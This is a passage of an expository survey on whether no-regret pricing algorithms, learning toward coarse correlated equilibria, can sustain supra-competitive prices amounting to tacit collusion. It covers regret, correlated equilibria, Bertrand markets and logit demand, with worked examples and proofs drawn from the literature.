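# Can learning toward coarse correlated equilibria produce tacit collusion among AI agents?

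## What coarse correlated equilibrium, regret and tacit collusion mean

Algorithmic pricing is the use of software to set prices and revise them as sales come in. Sellers on marketplaces such as Amazon, eBay and Airbnb use it, and many marketplaces offer such software to their sellers, as Hartline notes in *The Economics of No-Regret Learning Algorithms* (2026). Some of these programs learn by trying different prices, tracking the profits, and moving toward the prices that earned more. When competing sellers all let such programs set their prices, the result may be algorithmic collusion, in which prices end up above the competitive level even though each program works only for its own seller and nobody planned it.

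Many learning algorithms guarantee that, in the long run, no single price kept throughout would have earned the seller noticeably more. If every seller in a market has this guarantee, their joint behaviour approaches the market's coarse correlated equilibria, a concept that goes back to work by Moulin and Vial in 1978. In some markets these equilibria include high prices. A seller can then meet this fairly demanding standard while its customers overpay, and it is not obvious that anyone has colluded.

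### The pricing game

Researchers mostly study a simple market with repeated rounds. In each round, two sellers post prices without seeing the other's price for that round, buyers choose, and the sellers collect their profits. A single round is called the stage game, and the whole sequence is the repeated game. No stock or debt carries over, so the only link between rounds is what the sellers or their programs remember.

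The competitive price is the price at the Nash equilibrium of the stage game, where the two sellers choose their prices independently and neither could earn more by changing only its own. Economists usually take Nash equilibrium as the standard for competitive outcomes (*The Computable but Not Learnable Information-Value-Free Equilibria and Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion*, 2026). This price can be above cost, for instance when the products differ a little and some buyers will not switch to save a few cents. The monopoly price maximises the sellers' joint profit. Nisan and Zerah (2026) use it as the upper benchmark for measuring collusion in *Domination-Avoiding Learning Agents Cannot Collude*. Any price above the competitive one is supra-competitive, whatever its cause.

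A small market illustrates the definitions. Two sellers with no costs post whole-number prices. One buyer arrives each round, will pay at most 8, and buys from the cheaper seller. If the prices tie, each seller gets half the sale. This is the classic version of Bertrand competition, in which sellers choose prices and the lowest price takes all buyers. The monopoly price is 8. If both sellers post 3, each earns 1.5, but either could earn 2 by posting 2, so this is not a Nash equilibrium. If both post 2, each earns 1, and a seller that undercuts to 1 also earns 1, so neither gains by changing its price. Both posting 1 and both posting 0 are Nash equilibria as well. The examples below use 2, the highest of these three equilibrium prices, as the competitive price.

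### Equilibrium with a mediator

Nash equilibrium assumes that the sellers choose independently. Write $u_i(a_i, a_{-i})$ for the profit of seller $i$ when it posts $a_i$ and its rival posts $a_{-i}$, and let each seller draw its price from its own distribution, $\sigma_i$ and $\sigma_{-i}$. The pair is a Nash equilibrium if, in expected profit,

$$u_i(\sigma_i, \sigma_{-i}) \ge u_i(a_i', \sigma_{-i}) \quad \text{for every seller } i \text{ and every price } a_i'.$$

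Now suppose a mediator links the sellers' choices by drawing a pair of prices from a joint distribution $\sigma$ that both sellers know, then privately advising each seller to post its price from the pair. Whether the sellers follow this advice depends on when they may refuse it.

In a correlated equilibrium (CE), which Robert Aumann introduced in 1974, a seller hears its advice and may then refuse it. The advice carries information, since a seller told to post 8 can work out what its rival has probably heard. The distribution is a CE if obeying is still best after every piece of advice:

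$$\sum_{a_{-i}} \sigma(a_i, a_{-i}) \bigl( u_i(a_i, a_{-i}) - u_i(a_i', a_{-i}) \bigr) \ge 0 \quad \text{for all } i, a_i, a_i'.$$

In a coarse correlated equilibrium (CCE), a seller must accept or refuse before it hears anything. If it accepts, it posts whatever the mediator advises. If it refuses, it posts one fixed price of its own choosing. The distribution is a CCE if no seller prefers to refuse:

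$$\sum_{a} \sigma(a)\, u_i(a) \ge \sum_{a} \sigma(a)\, u_i(a_i', a_{-i}) \quad \text{for all } i, a_i'.$$

Every Nash equilibrium is a CE, and every CE is a CCE. The reverse is not always true. In a CCE, a seller must decide whether to refuse before seeing its recommended price, so it has fewer ways to profit from refusing, and more distributions qualify as CCEs. Hartline points out that a CCE in which the sellers' prices are statistically independent is a Nash equilibrium. So if a CCE allows higher prices than any Nash equilibrium does, the sellers' prices must be correlated.

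### Regret, and a record of four rounds

Markets of this kind have no mediator. What connects them to these equilibria is regret, which a seller can compute from the record of past prices. External regret (also called best-in-hindsight regret) is what the seller would have gained over $T$ rounds from the best single fixed price:

$$R_i^{\text{ext}} = \max_{a'} \sum_{t=1}^{T} u_i(a', a_{-i}^t) - \sum_{t=1}^{T} u_i(a_i^t, a_{-i}^t).$$

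Swap regret (also called calibrated regret) allows a finer kind of second-guessing. The seller goes through its prices one by one and asks, for each, whether some substitute would have done better in exactly the rounds where it used that price. With $f$ ranging over all such rules of substitution,

$$R_i^{\text{swap}} = \max_{f} \sum_{t=1}^{T} u_i(f(a_i^t), a_{-i}^t) - \sum_{t=1}^{T} u_i(a_i^t, a_{-i}^t).$$

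Swap regret is never smaller than external regret, because replacing every price with the same one is one of the substitution rules that swap regret covers. A no-regret learner is an algorithm whose average regret per round tends to zero, and it matters a great deal whether that is external or swap regret.

Take the small market again, and suppose both sellers post 3, 3, 3 and then 8.

| Round | Both sellers post | Each earns | Had it always posted 2 | Had it swapped 3 for 2 and 8 for 7 |
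| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 3 | 1.5 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 3 | 1.5 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 3 | 1.5 | 2 | 2 |
| 4 | 8 | 4 | 2 | 7 |
| Total | | 8.5 | 8 | 13 |

The best fixed price is 2. Always posting it would have earned the seller 8, compared with 7.5 for always posting 3 and 7 for always posting 7. The seller actually earned 8.5, so its external regret is 8 minus 8.5, or −0.5. Its swap regret is 13 minus 8.5, or 4.5.

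The uneven record passes the test because of the round at 8. A seller that always posts 2 wins every sale in the three cheap rounds, but it also sells for 2 in the round at 8, where it could have earned 4 by splitting the sale. A seller that always posts 7 does well in that round but sells nothing in the other three. No fixed price does well in both. If the two sellers had posted 3 in all four rounds, each would have earned 6, when always posting 2 would have earned 8, so each would have an external regret of 2. The steady price of 3 therefore fails the test, even though buyers pay less than they do under the uneven record.

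Both kinds of regret take the rival's past prices as given. If the sellers post 8 in all four rounds, each earns 16, while a fixed price of 7 would have earned 28 against the same rival prices. External regret is therefore 12, even if the rival would have responded to the first price of 7 with a price war. Regret ignores such retaliation, which affects what counts as collusion.

### From low regret to equilibrium

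The record becomes an equilibrium if a mediator draws one of the four rounds at random and advises each seller to post the price it posted in that round. The advice is 3 to both sellers with probability three quarters, and 8 to both with probability one quarter. A seller that accepts the advice earns 8.5/4 = 2.125 on average, while one that refuses before hearing it earns at most 2, so this is a CCE. It is not a CE, because a seller told to post 8 does better by posting 7, and one told to post 3 does better by posting 2.

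Hartline gives a short proof that, for any record of play, no player has external regret exactly when the empirical distribution (how often each combination of actions occurred) is a CCE, and no player has swap regret exactly when that distribution is a CE. The regret inequalities, divided by the number of rounds, are the equilibrium inequalities. Small regrets give approximate equilibria. *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits* (2019), a textbook by Aleksandrs Slivkins, states that the average distribution of play is a CCE up to an error equal to the regret per round. *The concentration game* (2026) states both results for any number of players, with the largest regret among the players as the error.

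*Algorithmic Collusion Without Threats* (2024), by Eshwar Arunachaleswaran, Natalie Collina, Aaron Roth and two colleagues, proves that in this kind of market, with an evenly spaced grid of prices, no CE uses a price more than two steps above zero. No CE can contain the highest price, because some other choice beats it. Once that price is gone, the same reasoning removes the next one, and so on until only the lowest prices remain. With whole-number prices the limit is 2, so neither the 3s nor the 8 could appear in any CE. Two sellers in this market must therefore end up at competitive prices if they have vanishing swap regret, but can end up at higher prices if they have only vanishing external regret.

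Simple algorithms can achieve low regret. James Hannan showed in 1957 that a player can guarantee vanishing external regret whatever the other players do. A standard modern method, exponential weights (or multiplicative weights), picks each action with a probability that grows exponentially with the total payoff that action would have earned so far. By the bound in Hartline's review, a seller choosing among 15 prices for a million rounds can hold its expected external regret to about a third of one per cent of the largest possible profit per round. This assumes the seller can see what every price would have earned. If it sees only its own profits, it has to experiment, and the comparable bound is a little under two per cent. Low swap regret is also achievable, but by the sharper bound that Hartline mentions, a seller with 15 prices needs about 15 times as many rounds to reach the same precision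 as for external regret.

Two papers established the link between learning and correlated equilibrium. In *Calibrated Learning and Correlated Equilibrium*, Foster and Vohra (1997) had each player forecast the other's next action and choose the best response to the forecast, with a fixed rule for breaking ties. The forecasts must be calibrated, as a weather forecaster's are if it rains on 70 per cent of the days given a 70 per cent chance of rain. Foster and Vohra proved that the record of play then approaches the set of correlated equilibria. This happens because a seller posts a price of 3 only in rounds when its forecast makes 3 the best response. Calibration means that the forecasts match what the rival did over those rounds. So 3 was a best response to the rival's actual behaviour in those rounds, which is the condition for correlated equilibrium. They also showed that a player can, by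 randomising, keep its forecasts calibrated with high probability against any opponent.

Hart and Mas-Colell (2000), in *A Simple Adaptive Procedure Leading to Correlated Equilibrium*, replaced forecasting with a simpler rule called regret matching. After each round, a player calculates how much more each alternative would have earned in all the rounds where it used the action it has just taken. It switches to the better alternatives with probabilities proportional to those gains, and otherwise repeats its last action. In the four rounds above, the seller posted 8 only in the last one. In that round, a price of 7 would have earned it 3 more, a price of 6 would have earned it 2 more, and a price of 5 would have earned it 1 more. If it switches, it chooses 7, 6 or 5 with probabilities in the ratio 3:2:1. Hart and Mas-Colell proved that if every player follows this rule, the empirical distribution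 of play converges to the set of correlated equilibria with probability one.

Both theorems establish only that the record converges to a set. Play itself may never settle. Hartline describes two players in a version of rock-paper-scissors who keep best-responding to each other's last move. They cycle through six pairs of moves forever, while the record converges to an even mixture of the six. Hart and Mas-Colell warn that the record may not settle on one distribution either, since it can get ever closer to the set while still moving along it. The theorems also don't single out a particular member of the set. Foster and Vohra found that in almost every game, each CE is the limit of some pair of calibrated forecasting rules. Nisan and Zerah cite the corresponding fact for CCEs, that for each one, some no-external-regret learners converge to it. If a market has some CCEs with low prices and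 others with high prices, a buyer who knows only that the sellers have no external regret can't tell which to expect.

Two rival sellers have no mediator to tell them both to post 8 in the same round. Hart and Mas-Colell answer that the sellers' common history takes the mediator's place. Both sellers observe the same past and condition their choices on it, so those choices become correlated without the sellers exchanging messages.

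### Tacit collusion

Economists distinguish collusion from high prices. Harrington (2019), in *Developing Competition Law for Collusion by Autonomous Artificial Agents*, defines collusion as the use of strategies that contain a reward–punishment scheme: a firm that keeps its price up can expect its rivals to do the same, and a firm that cuts its price can expect them to punish it. The scheme leads to high prices, but high prices can also have other causes. Harrington gives the example of firms that lobby a government to set a price floor.

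In the small market, such a scheme could have both sellers post 8 until either cuts its price, and then post 2 forever. Each earns 4 per round while the price is 8. A seller that undercuts to 7 gains 3 once, then loses 3 in every later round because it earns 1 instead of 4. Cheating is therefore profitable only for a seller that values next round's profit at less than half of this round's. The threat is credible because 2 is a Nash price, so neither seller gains by refusing to carry out the punishment. The scheme is an equilibrium of the repeated game, but the steady price of 8 is not a CCE of the stage game because it leaves the external regret of 12 worked out above. The record 3, 3, 3, 8, by contrast, has no external regret and no visible punishment, so a test that detects one of these forms of high pricing may miss the other.

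Lawyers use the word differently. American courts look for an agreement between competitors, and tacit collusion is roughly what is left when rivals coordinate without one. The US Supreme Court's definition of 1993, which the law firm Winston & Strawn quotes, describes a process, "not in itself unlawful", by which firms in a concentrated market reach a supra-competitive price by recognising their shared interests. Harrington (2021), in *Tacit Collusion and Competition Policy*, puts the principle in a line: "The process is unlawful, not the outcome." (He counts as tacit all collusion that is not explicit, including cases where courts have inferred an agreement from indirect evidence, so even the legal usage has loose edges.)

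The economists' definition is harder to apply to learning algorithms, because simulated sellers can keep prices high without punishing anyone. *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence* (2026) cites work by Banchio and Mantegazza on "spontaneous coupling", in which the sellers' estimation errors become correlated and keep prices high. The vocabulary is also unsettled, and the same paper cites a survey that sorts the debate into "spurious", "genuine" and "authentic" collusion. Below, tacit collusion means high prices that rivals sustain by adjusting to one another without an agreement, and the definition leaves open whether threats are needed.

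This subject involves three questions that are easily confused. The first is whether any of the equilibria that a no-regret guarantee allows have high prices. The answer depends on the market. *Online Optimization Algorithms in Repeated Price Competition* (2024), by Martin Bichler, Julius Durmann and Matthias Oberlechner, finds that with linear demand, where sales respond gradually to price, prices in every CCE stay near the Nash price, while all-or-nothing demand allows CCEs with prices well above it.

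A CCE can exist without learners reaching it. Nisan and Zerah prove that CCEs with arbitrarily high prices exist in one market with similar products, but when they ran two standard no-external-regret algorithms in a market of the same family, prices went to the competitive level.

Experts disagree about whether it is collusion if learners do reach such an outcome. Roth and his colleagues use the word in the title of a paper about prices that no threat supports. Hartline told Quanta Magazine, for *The Game Theory of How Algorithms Can Drive Up Prices*, that cases like theirs do not qualify, saying "Collusion is a two-way thing". Suppose a regulator finds the prices 3, 3, 3, 8 repeated for a year. Buyers have paid 17 for every four units, when they would have paid at most 8 under competition, and neither seller has any external regret. Under Harrington's definition, the regulator still cannot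 say whether the sellers colluded, because that depends on what each would have done after a price cut that never happened.

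## Two sellers when the lowest price takes the whole market

The two sellers with the record 3, 3, 3, 8 charged 4.25 on average, a little over half the monopoly price of 8, and neither had any external regret. Other records are worse for the buyer. If the sellers can set prices in finer steps, a coarse correlated equilibrium in this market allows an average price of up to 2/e of the monopoly price, or about 74 per cent, even though the competitive price is close to zero.

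When sellers offer the same product and the cheapest takes every sale, each can gain by slightly undercutting the other, so standard theory predicts that two sellers are enough to bring the price down to cost. Real firms often charge well above cost, a mismatch economists call the Bertrand paradox. In 2010, Nadav and Piliouras proposed resolving it by assuming only that firms have no external regret, not that they reach a Nash equilibrium. Even two firms can then make significant profits, as *Beating the Best Nash without Regret* (Ligett and Piliouras, 2011) recounts. *Correlated and Coarse Equilibria of Single-Item Auctions* (Feldman, Lucier and Nisan, 2016) derives the exact limit for bidders in an auction, where low bids correspond to high prices. *Breaking Algorithmic Collusion in Human-AI Ecosystems* (Collina, Arunachaleswaran and Jagadeesan, 2025) applies the same mathematics to sellers.

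### Building the equilibrium

Suppose the market still has zero costs and one buyer per round, but the buyer will pay at most 1 and sellers can set any price from 0 to 1. The monopoly price is then 1 and the Nash price is 0.

Suppose both sellers always post the same price $x$, which changes at random from round to round according to

$$\Pr(x \ge p) = \min\left(1, \frac{B}{p}\right) \quad \text{for } 0 < p \le 1,$$

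where $B$ is some number between 0 and 1. The price never falls below $B$, and it is exactly 1 with probability $B$. Auction theorists call this an equal revenue distribution, because of what happens to a seller that refuses to take part and posts a fixed price $p$ instead.

That seller makes a sale when $x$ is above $p$, which happens with probability at most $B/p$, so it earns at most $p \times B/p = B$ per round. If it doubles its fixed price, it sells half as often and earns the same. If it sets a price below $B$, it sells in every round but earns less than $B$.

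A seller that takes part earns half of $x$ on average. The mean of $x$ is the area under the curve $\Pr(x \ge p)$:

$$\mathbb{E}[x] = \int_0^B 1\, dp + \int_B^1 \frac{B}{p}\, dp = B\left(1 + \ln\frac{1}{B}\right).$$

The distribution is a CCE if taking part earns at least as much as the best fixed price:

$$\frac{B}{2}\left(1 + \ln\frac{1}{B}\right) \ge B, \quad \text{which means} \quad B \le \frac{1}{e}.$$

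The mean price rises with $B$, so the sellers do best at $B = 1/e$, or about 0.37. Half the mean price then equals $B$ exactly, which makes the mean price 2/e, or about 0.74. Each seller earns 0.37 per round, and no fixed price earns more:

| Fixed price | Share of rounds in which it wins the sale | Profit per round |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.30 | 100% | 0.30 |
| 0.37 | 100% | 0.37 |
| 0.50 | 74% | 0.37 |
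| 0.74 | 50% | 0.37 |
| 0.99 | 37% | 0.37 |
| 1.00 | ties in 37% | 0.18 |

In more than a third of all rounds, both sellers charge the full monopoly price. The cheaper rounds make the high prices sustainable, as in the record 3, 3, 3, 8, because no fixed price does well in both kinds of round.

No other CCE in this market has a higher average price, even if the sellers post different prices from each other. The argument of Feldman and colleagues, translated from bids to prices, takes only a few lines. Let $y$ be the lower of the two prices in a round, so that the sellers' joint profit is $\mathbb{E}[y]$, and let $\alpha$ be half of it. At least one seller earns no more than $\alpha$. If this seller posted a fixed price $p$, it would win whenever its rival's price was above $p$, which happens at least as often as $y$ is above $p$. In a CCE this must not pay, so $p \Pr(y > p) \le \alpha$ for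 every $p$. By the same integral as before,

$$2\alpha = \mathbb{E}[y] \le \alpha\left(1 + \ln\frac{1}{\alpha}\right),$$

so $\alpha$ is at most 1/e and the average price is at most 2/e.

### A seller that uses its own price as information

The arrangement breaks down if a seller can change its price based on the one it was about to post. Because the two prices always match, a seller about to post 0.80 knows that its rival will also post 0.80. It can earn 0.40 by posting 0.80, or almost 0.80 by posting 0.79. Undercutting slightly at every price would nearly double the seller's profit, from 0.37 to 0.74 per round. The seller's external regret is zero but its swap regret is about 0.37 per round, so the distribution is a CCE but not a CE.

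Jann and Schottmüller (2015), in *Correlated equilibria in homogeneous good Bertrand competition*, prove that when two or more sellers have the same cost, the only CE is the Nash equilibrium, in which price equals cost. Their 2014 working paper explains why this is hard to prove when prices are continuous. One cannot rule out prices one by one from the highest down, because every price is a best response to something the rival might do. For example, if the rival gives the product away, every price earns zero profit.

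Their proof uses the top quarter of the price range instead. Suppose that in some CE, the highest price at which sales take place is 1. Now let one seller post 0.75 whenever its advice is higher, and otherwise follow the advice. It loses at most 0.25 on each sale it would have made anyway. But it also wins new sales, at 0.75 each, when its rival would have undercut it with a price between 0.75 and its advised price. Jann and Schottmüller first show that one can treat the sellers as interchangeable and ignore ties, so these new sales are as frequent as the old ones. The change therefore raises the seller's profit, which means the supposed CE is not an equilibrium.

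The theorem covers any demand that does not increase with price, as long as a monopolist's profit is finite. The finite-profit condition matters because a market with unlimited monopoly profit has Nash equilibria with any positive level of profit, a 1999 result by Baye and Morgan that Jann and Schottmüller cite.

Prices in real markets move in cents rather than continuously. *Revisiting the Bertrand Paradox via Equilibrium Analysis of No-regret Learners* (Maiti, Liu and colleagues, 2026) confirms that the same result holds on an evenly spaced grid of $k$ prices, $1/k, 2/k, \ldots, 1$. In any CE between two sellers with equal costs, neither earns more per round than one price step times the number of units that buyers would take at one step above cost. With a hundred prices and constant demand, this limit is one per cent of monopoly profit. *Algorithmic Collusion Without Threats* had already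 established a similar limit for constant demand, and Maiti and colleagues extend it to every non-increasing demand function.

### More than two sellers

With $n$ sellers posting the same random price, each earns $x/n$ on average, while a fixed price still earns at most $B$. The condition for a CCE becomes

$$\frac{B}{n}\left(1 + \ln\frac{1}{B}\right) \ge B, \quad \text{which means} \quad B \le e^{-(n-1)}.$$

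At the largest allowed $B$, the mean price is $n$ times $B$, so joint profit as a share of monopoly profit is

$$n\, e^{-(n-1)}.$$

Feldman and colleagues prove that this limit is also exact. The argument for two sellers still applies, with $\alpha$ now equal to $1/n$ of the average lowest price.

The decline is steep because the mean price grows only logarithmically as the price range widens. It starts at $B$ and increases by another $B$ each time the ratio of the highest price to the lowest is multiplied by $e$, or about 2.7. Since $n$ sellers must share the mean price, it has to be $n$ times what a fixed price can earn. Buyers will not pay more than 1, so each additional seller lowers the bottom of the range by a factor of $e$. A market without a ceiling on profit behaves so differently because its price range can widen without limit.

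| Sellers | Lowest price, also each seller's profit | Mean price, also joint profit | Upper bound of Maiti and colleagues, for a very fine grid |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 0.37 | 0.74 | 2.00 |
| 3 | 0.14 | 0.41 | 1.82 |
| 4 | 0.05 | 0.20 | 1.47 |
| 5 | 0.02 | 0.09 | 1.12 |
| 6 | 0.007 | 0.04 | 0.81 |
| 10 | 0.0001 | 0.001 | 0.18 |

The last column comes from a theorem that Maiti and colleagues prove for any non-increasing demand function. For constant demand and zero costs, it limits joint profit to

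$$\frac{4}{k} + n\, e^{1 - n/2}.$$

Joint profit cannot exceed the monopoly profit of 1, so this bound is uninformative with fewer than six sellers, and at six it is still about twenty times the true maximum. The bound is loose because of how the proof handles the price grid. To absorb a small rounding term, Maiti and colleagues drop half of the joint profit in one inequality, which halves the decay rate in the exponent. As the grid becomes finer, the rounding term vanishes, and the same steps without dropping that half recover $n\,e^{-(n-1)}$.

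Their numerical results are closer to the truth than their bound. They computed the most profitable CCE directly for two sellers and every grid size from 10 to 100 prices. Each seller's share of monopoly profit settled near 1/e as the grid became finer, which matches the derivation above. They then held the grid at 100 prices and increased the number of sellers from two to ten. Profits fell exponentially and were negligible beyond five sellers.

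The limit also holds if only some of the sellers have no external regret. Collina and colleagues prove that with $M$ such sellers, the average price is at most $M e^{-(M-1)}$, up to terms that vanish with a finer grid and more rounds, whatever the other sellers do. For example, if four of ten sellers have no external regret, the average price is at most about 0.20. At least one of those four earns no more than a quarter of the average price, so the earlier argument applies to that seller. With only one such seller, the bound is 1, which doesn't rule out any average price.

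Low external regret is therefore a weak safeguard against collusion in a market with two or three sellers, but a strong one in a market with six. The protection with six sellers depends on the products being identical, so that a seller with a slightly lower price takes every sale.

### Other demand curves

Constant demand is a special case because the buyer takes one unit at any price up to 1, so raising the price within that range doesn't reduce sales. Maiti and colleagues ask whether high-price CCEs still exist when sales fall as the price rises. They prove that for two sellers with equal costs and any non-increasing demand function, some CCE gives each seller at least $1/(4e^2)$ of monopoly profit, about 3.4 per cent.

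The construction is the one above, with profit in place of price. Let $s(p)$ be the profit of a seller that serves the whole market at price $p$, and let $S(p)$ be the largest value of $s$ at any price up to $p$. Both sellers post the same random price $x$, with

$$\Pr(x \ge p) = \min\left(1, \frac{B}{S(p)}\right)$$

for prices up to the monopoly price, and they never go higher. A seller that fixes its price at $p$ earns at most $s(p) \times B/S(p)$, which is no more than $B$.

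The figure of 3.4 per cent is much lower than the 37 per cent for constant demand, mostly because the theorem also has to hold on coarse grids. If only a few prices are available, profit can nearly double from one price to the next, so Maiti and colleagues cautiously set $B$ at $1/(2e^2)$ of monopoly profit, or 6.8 per cent. This is halved to 3.4 per cent to cover grids so coarse that a price one step above cost already earns 6.8 per cent. For those grids, the proof uses the outcome in which both sellers post that price, which is a Nash equilibrium and not supra-competitive. With constant demand and no costs, this happens only if there are 14 prices or fewer.

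On a fine grid, the shape of demand hardly matters. If $s(p)$ rises continuously up to the monopoly price, choosing a price amounts to choosing a level of profit, and the seller that chooses the lower level gets it. The market then works like the constant-demand market, with monopoly profit as the maximum, so each seller can earn 1/e of monopoly profit. Maiti and colleagues ran computations for linear, quadratic and exponential demand at several cost levels, and found the same behaviour as for constant demand.

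Suppose that demand is linear, as in the case Nadav and Piliouras studied, with buyers taking $1 - p$ units at price $p$, and that costs are zero. A monopolist charges 0.50 and earns 0.25. In the most profitable CCE, the two sellers' common price ranges from about 0.10 to 0.50 and averages about 0.30. They charge the monopoly price in 37 per cent of rounds but together earn 74 per cent of monopoly profit. Bichler, Durmann and Oberlechner found prices close to the Nash price under linear demand, but in their model a small price cut wins only a few extra sales, whereas here it wins the whole market.

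### When only some sellers have no swap regret

Two sellers can sustain high prices if both have only the external-regret guarantee, but not if both have the swap-regret guarantee. Maiti and colleagues prove that, with two sellers, having just one with the swap-regret guarantee is not enough to restore competition, even though that seller would undercut whenever its own price revealed an opportunity.

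In their counterexample, Seller 1 has no swap regret and Seller 2 has no external regret. Seller 1 draws its price $x$ from an equal revenue distribution. Seller 2 prices one step above $x$ half the time and at $x/2$ the other half. Seller 1 therefore wins half of the sales and earns $x/2$ on average. If it posts a little less than $x$, it still wins only half the time, and at a lower price. To win every sale, it has to go below $x/2$, which earns it less than $x/2$. If it goes one step above $x$, it can at best tie. So whatever price Seller 1 draws, it has no reason to change it.

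Seller 2 could earn much more by adjusting its price according to the price it is about to set. When it is about to lose by one step, it could undercut, and when it is about to sell at half of $x$, it could charge nearly twice as much. But external regret compares its profit only with what a fixed price would earn. Seller 2 wins half the sales at half of $x$, so it earns a quarter of the mean of $x$, which exceeds $B$ if the range of prices is wide enough.

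Maiti and colleagues call a price high if its markup stays above some constant fraction of the monopoly markup however fine the grid becomes, and the constant can be tiny. In this proof, the lowest price is about $1/e^{10}$ of the highest, which guarantees an average $x$ of only about 0.0002 when costs are zero. If the grid has fewer than about 66,000 prices above cost, the proof uses the competitive outcome instead. The example can support higher prices than these constants suggest. With very fine prices, the range can start at $1/e^3$, or about 0.05. Seller 1 then earns about 0.10 per round and Seller 2 about 0.05, so together they make 15 per cent of monopoly profit, compared with the 74 per cent available when both sellers have only the external-regret guarantee.

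A second seller with no swap regret removes the possibility. Maiti and colleagues prove that in a market with three or more sellers and equal costs, two such sellers are enough to hold every seller's profit to about one price step, for any non-increasing demand. In a round where the sale price is the highest it ever reaches, both sellers with no swap regret must be posting that price or more. The one with the higher price wins at most a share of the sale, and it can infer this from its own price. It would do better by lowering its price, unless the sale price is already within two steps of cost. This argument holds whatever the other sellers do, and they can only push the price down further.

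### Unequal costs

A seller with lower costs than its rival can undercut it and still make a profit, so prices above the low-cost seller's cost are no sign of coordination. Jann and Schottmüller show that the market price in any CE is at most the second-lowest cost among the sellers. Maiti and colleagues prove the matching result for two sellers on a price grid. If the cost gap is larger than one price step, the high-cost seller earns nothing in any CE.

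CCEs again allow more. For a broad class of demand functions, including constant, linear, quadratic and exponential ones, Maiti and colleagues construct a CCE in which each seller earns a constant fraction of what it could earn as a monopolist. In most rounds, the low-cost seller sells at a price below its rival's cost, and the rival posts one step higher and sells nothing. In the remaining rounds, both post the same random price above the higher cost. The low-cost seller could instead always post a high price, but it would profit only in these high-price rounds. They make up less than 3.4 per cent of rounds, so buyers in this equilibrium usually pay less than the high-cost seller's cost. Computations suggest that other CCEs are better for the high-cost seller. When Maiti and colleagues looked for the best one for that seller, both sellers' shares of their monopoly profits stayed roughly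 constant as the cost gap widened, until the higher cost came close to the most that buyers would pay.

They also show that when costs differ, a single seller with no swap regret may not bring prices down, whether that seller has the lower or the higher cost. They prove this only for some pair of costs, and the two costs in the proof differ by about one part in 800,000 of the highest price. The result therefore has little bearing on markets where one seller has a real cost advantage.

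Within the limits that a CE sets, prices can depend on details of the algorithms, so a guarantee of no swap regret is not always enough to predict them. Maiti and colleagues ran pairs of learners with no swap regret for ten million rounds, on a grid of 100 prices with constant demand and zero cost for Seller 1. When Seller 2's cost was 0.5, the most common sale price was about 0.5, as expected. When Seller 2's cost was 1, so that it could never make a profit, a CE would have allowed Seller 1 to sell at about 1 every time, but the most common price was about 0.8. It fell to about 0.7 when Seller 1 had a higher learning rate (a setting that controls how strongly the algorithm reacts to recent results), and rose to about 0.9 when Seller 2 had the higher rate. Maiti and colleagues suggest that a faster Seller 1 undercuts sooner, while a faster Seller 2 moves sooner to high prices, where it avoids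 losses.

### From existence to actual algorithms

All the high-price results above are existence results. Directly after their main theorem, Maiti and colleagues warn that claims about specific learners "cannot be derived from the no-external-regret property alone". Such claims also require knowing how the learners explore and update prices.

To prove that every CCE has learners that converge to it, Maiti and colleagues construct unusual learners. For a run of $T$ rounds, they write out a cycle of at most $\sqrt{T}$ rounds that contains each pair of prices in the proportion the equilibrium requires. Each learner repeats the cycle as long as the other does. If one sees an unexpected price, it switches permanently to a standard no-regret algorithm. In a run of a million rounds, the cycle for the 2/e equilibrium would give each learner a list of up to 1,000 prices, about 37% of them the monopoly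 price.

These programs satisfy the formal definition, since each has vanishing regret against any rival, but they also contain the same price list. Two sellers are unlikely to write identical lists independently, and if they wrote them together, an investigator could look for an ordinary agreement. The construction therefore proves that a no-regret guarantee does not exclude high prices, but it is weak evidence that independent learners would reach them.

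Learners can also be scripted to reach a competitive outcome. *Limits and limitations of no-regret learning in games* (Monnot and Piliouras, 2017) designs learners whose average regret stays below any chosen level against every opponent, and which settle close to a Nash equilibrium when they play each other. The learners first try all combinations of actions, then communicate their payoffs through their moves, compute an equilibrium and play it. They keep checking that the others are playing it too, and return to a standard no-regret algorithm for a while if one does not. In the pricing market, such learners would end up near the competitive price. The external-regret guarantee alone therefore allows two sellers any average price from about 0 to 0.74.

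The high-price equilibria also depend on the exact definition of equilibrium. *Semicoarse Correlated Equilibria and LP-Based Guarantees for Gradient Dynamics in Normal-Form Games* (2025) considers a concept slightly stricter than CCE that comes from the study of learners that shift gradually towards more profitable actions. On a price grid with steps of 1/50, some CCEs are far from the competitive price, but under the stricter concept every combination of prices that occurs with positive probability is a Nash equilibrium of the stage game. Some common learners avoid the high prices in practice, as in the simulations of Nisan and Zerah.

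## Two sellers of similar products: where common learning algorithms settle

In the markets discussed so far, a seller that charged a cent more than its rival sold nothing. When products are only similar, some buyers stay with the more expensive one because they prefer it. Undercutting then wins fewer sales, and the competitive price is above cost. Most simulations of pricing algorithms use a market of this kind.

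### Logit demand

The usual model is logit demand. Nisan and Zerah write it for two sellers whose products have the same quality $a$ and the same unit cost $c$. Buyers can also take an outside option of quality $a_0$, which usually means buying nothing. If seller $i$ posts $p_i$ and its rival posts $p_{-i}$, seller $i$'s share of the buyers is

$$Q_i = \frac{1}{1 + e^{\mu(p_i - p_{-i})} + e^{\mu(p_i - a + a_0)}},$$

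where $\mu$ measures how sensitive buyers are to price. The denominator counts the seller's own buyers as 1 and adds, in proportion, the rival's buyers and those who take the outside option. A seller that charges $d$ more than its rival sells $e^{-\mu d}$ times as much. With $\mu = 4$, a seller that is dearer by 0.10 still sells two thirds as much as its rival, and one that is dearer by 0.50 sells about 14 per cent as much. As $\mu$ grows, the market approaches the one in which the lowest price takes every sale.

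A seller that raises its price earns more from each buyer who stays and loses the buyers who leave. At the competitive price these effects balance for both sellers, which gives

$$p^* = c + \frac{1}{\mu\,(1 - Q^*)},$$

where $Q^*$ is each seller's share of the buyers when both post $p^*$.

The benchmark market in this literature has $a = 2$, $a_0 = 0$, $c = 1$ and $\mu = 4$. Its competitive price is about 1.47 and its monopoly price about 1.92. About 6 per cent of buyers take the outside option at the competitive price, and about 27 per cent at the monopoly price.

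If there is no outside option, every buyer buys from one of the two sellers, whatever the prices. $Q^*$ is then one half, and the competitive price is $c + 2/\mu$. Sellers that raise their prices together lose no buyers, so there is no finite monopoly price.

### A coarse correlated equilibrium with two prices

For the version without an outside option, Nisan and Zerah prove that a CCE can keep both sellers' prices above any given level. Their construction needs only two prices. For example, with zero cost and $\mu = 1$, the competitive price is 2. In the CCE, both sellers post 10 with probability 1000/1010, or about 99 per cent, and otherwise both post 1000.

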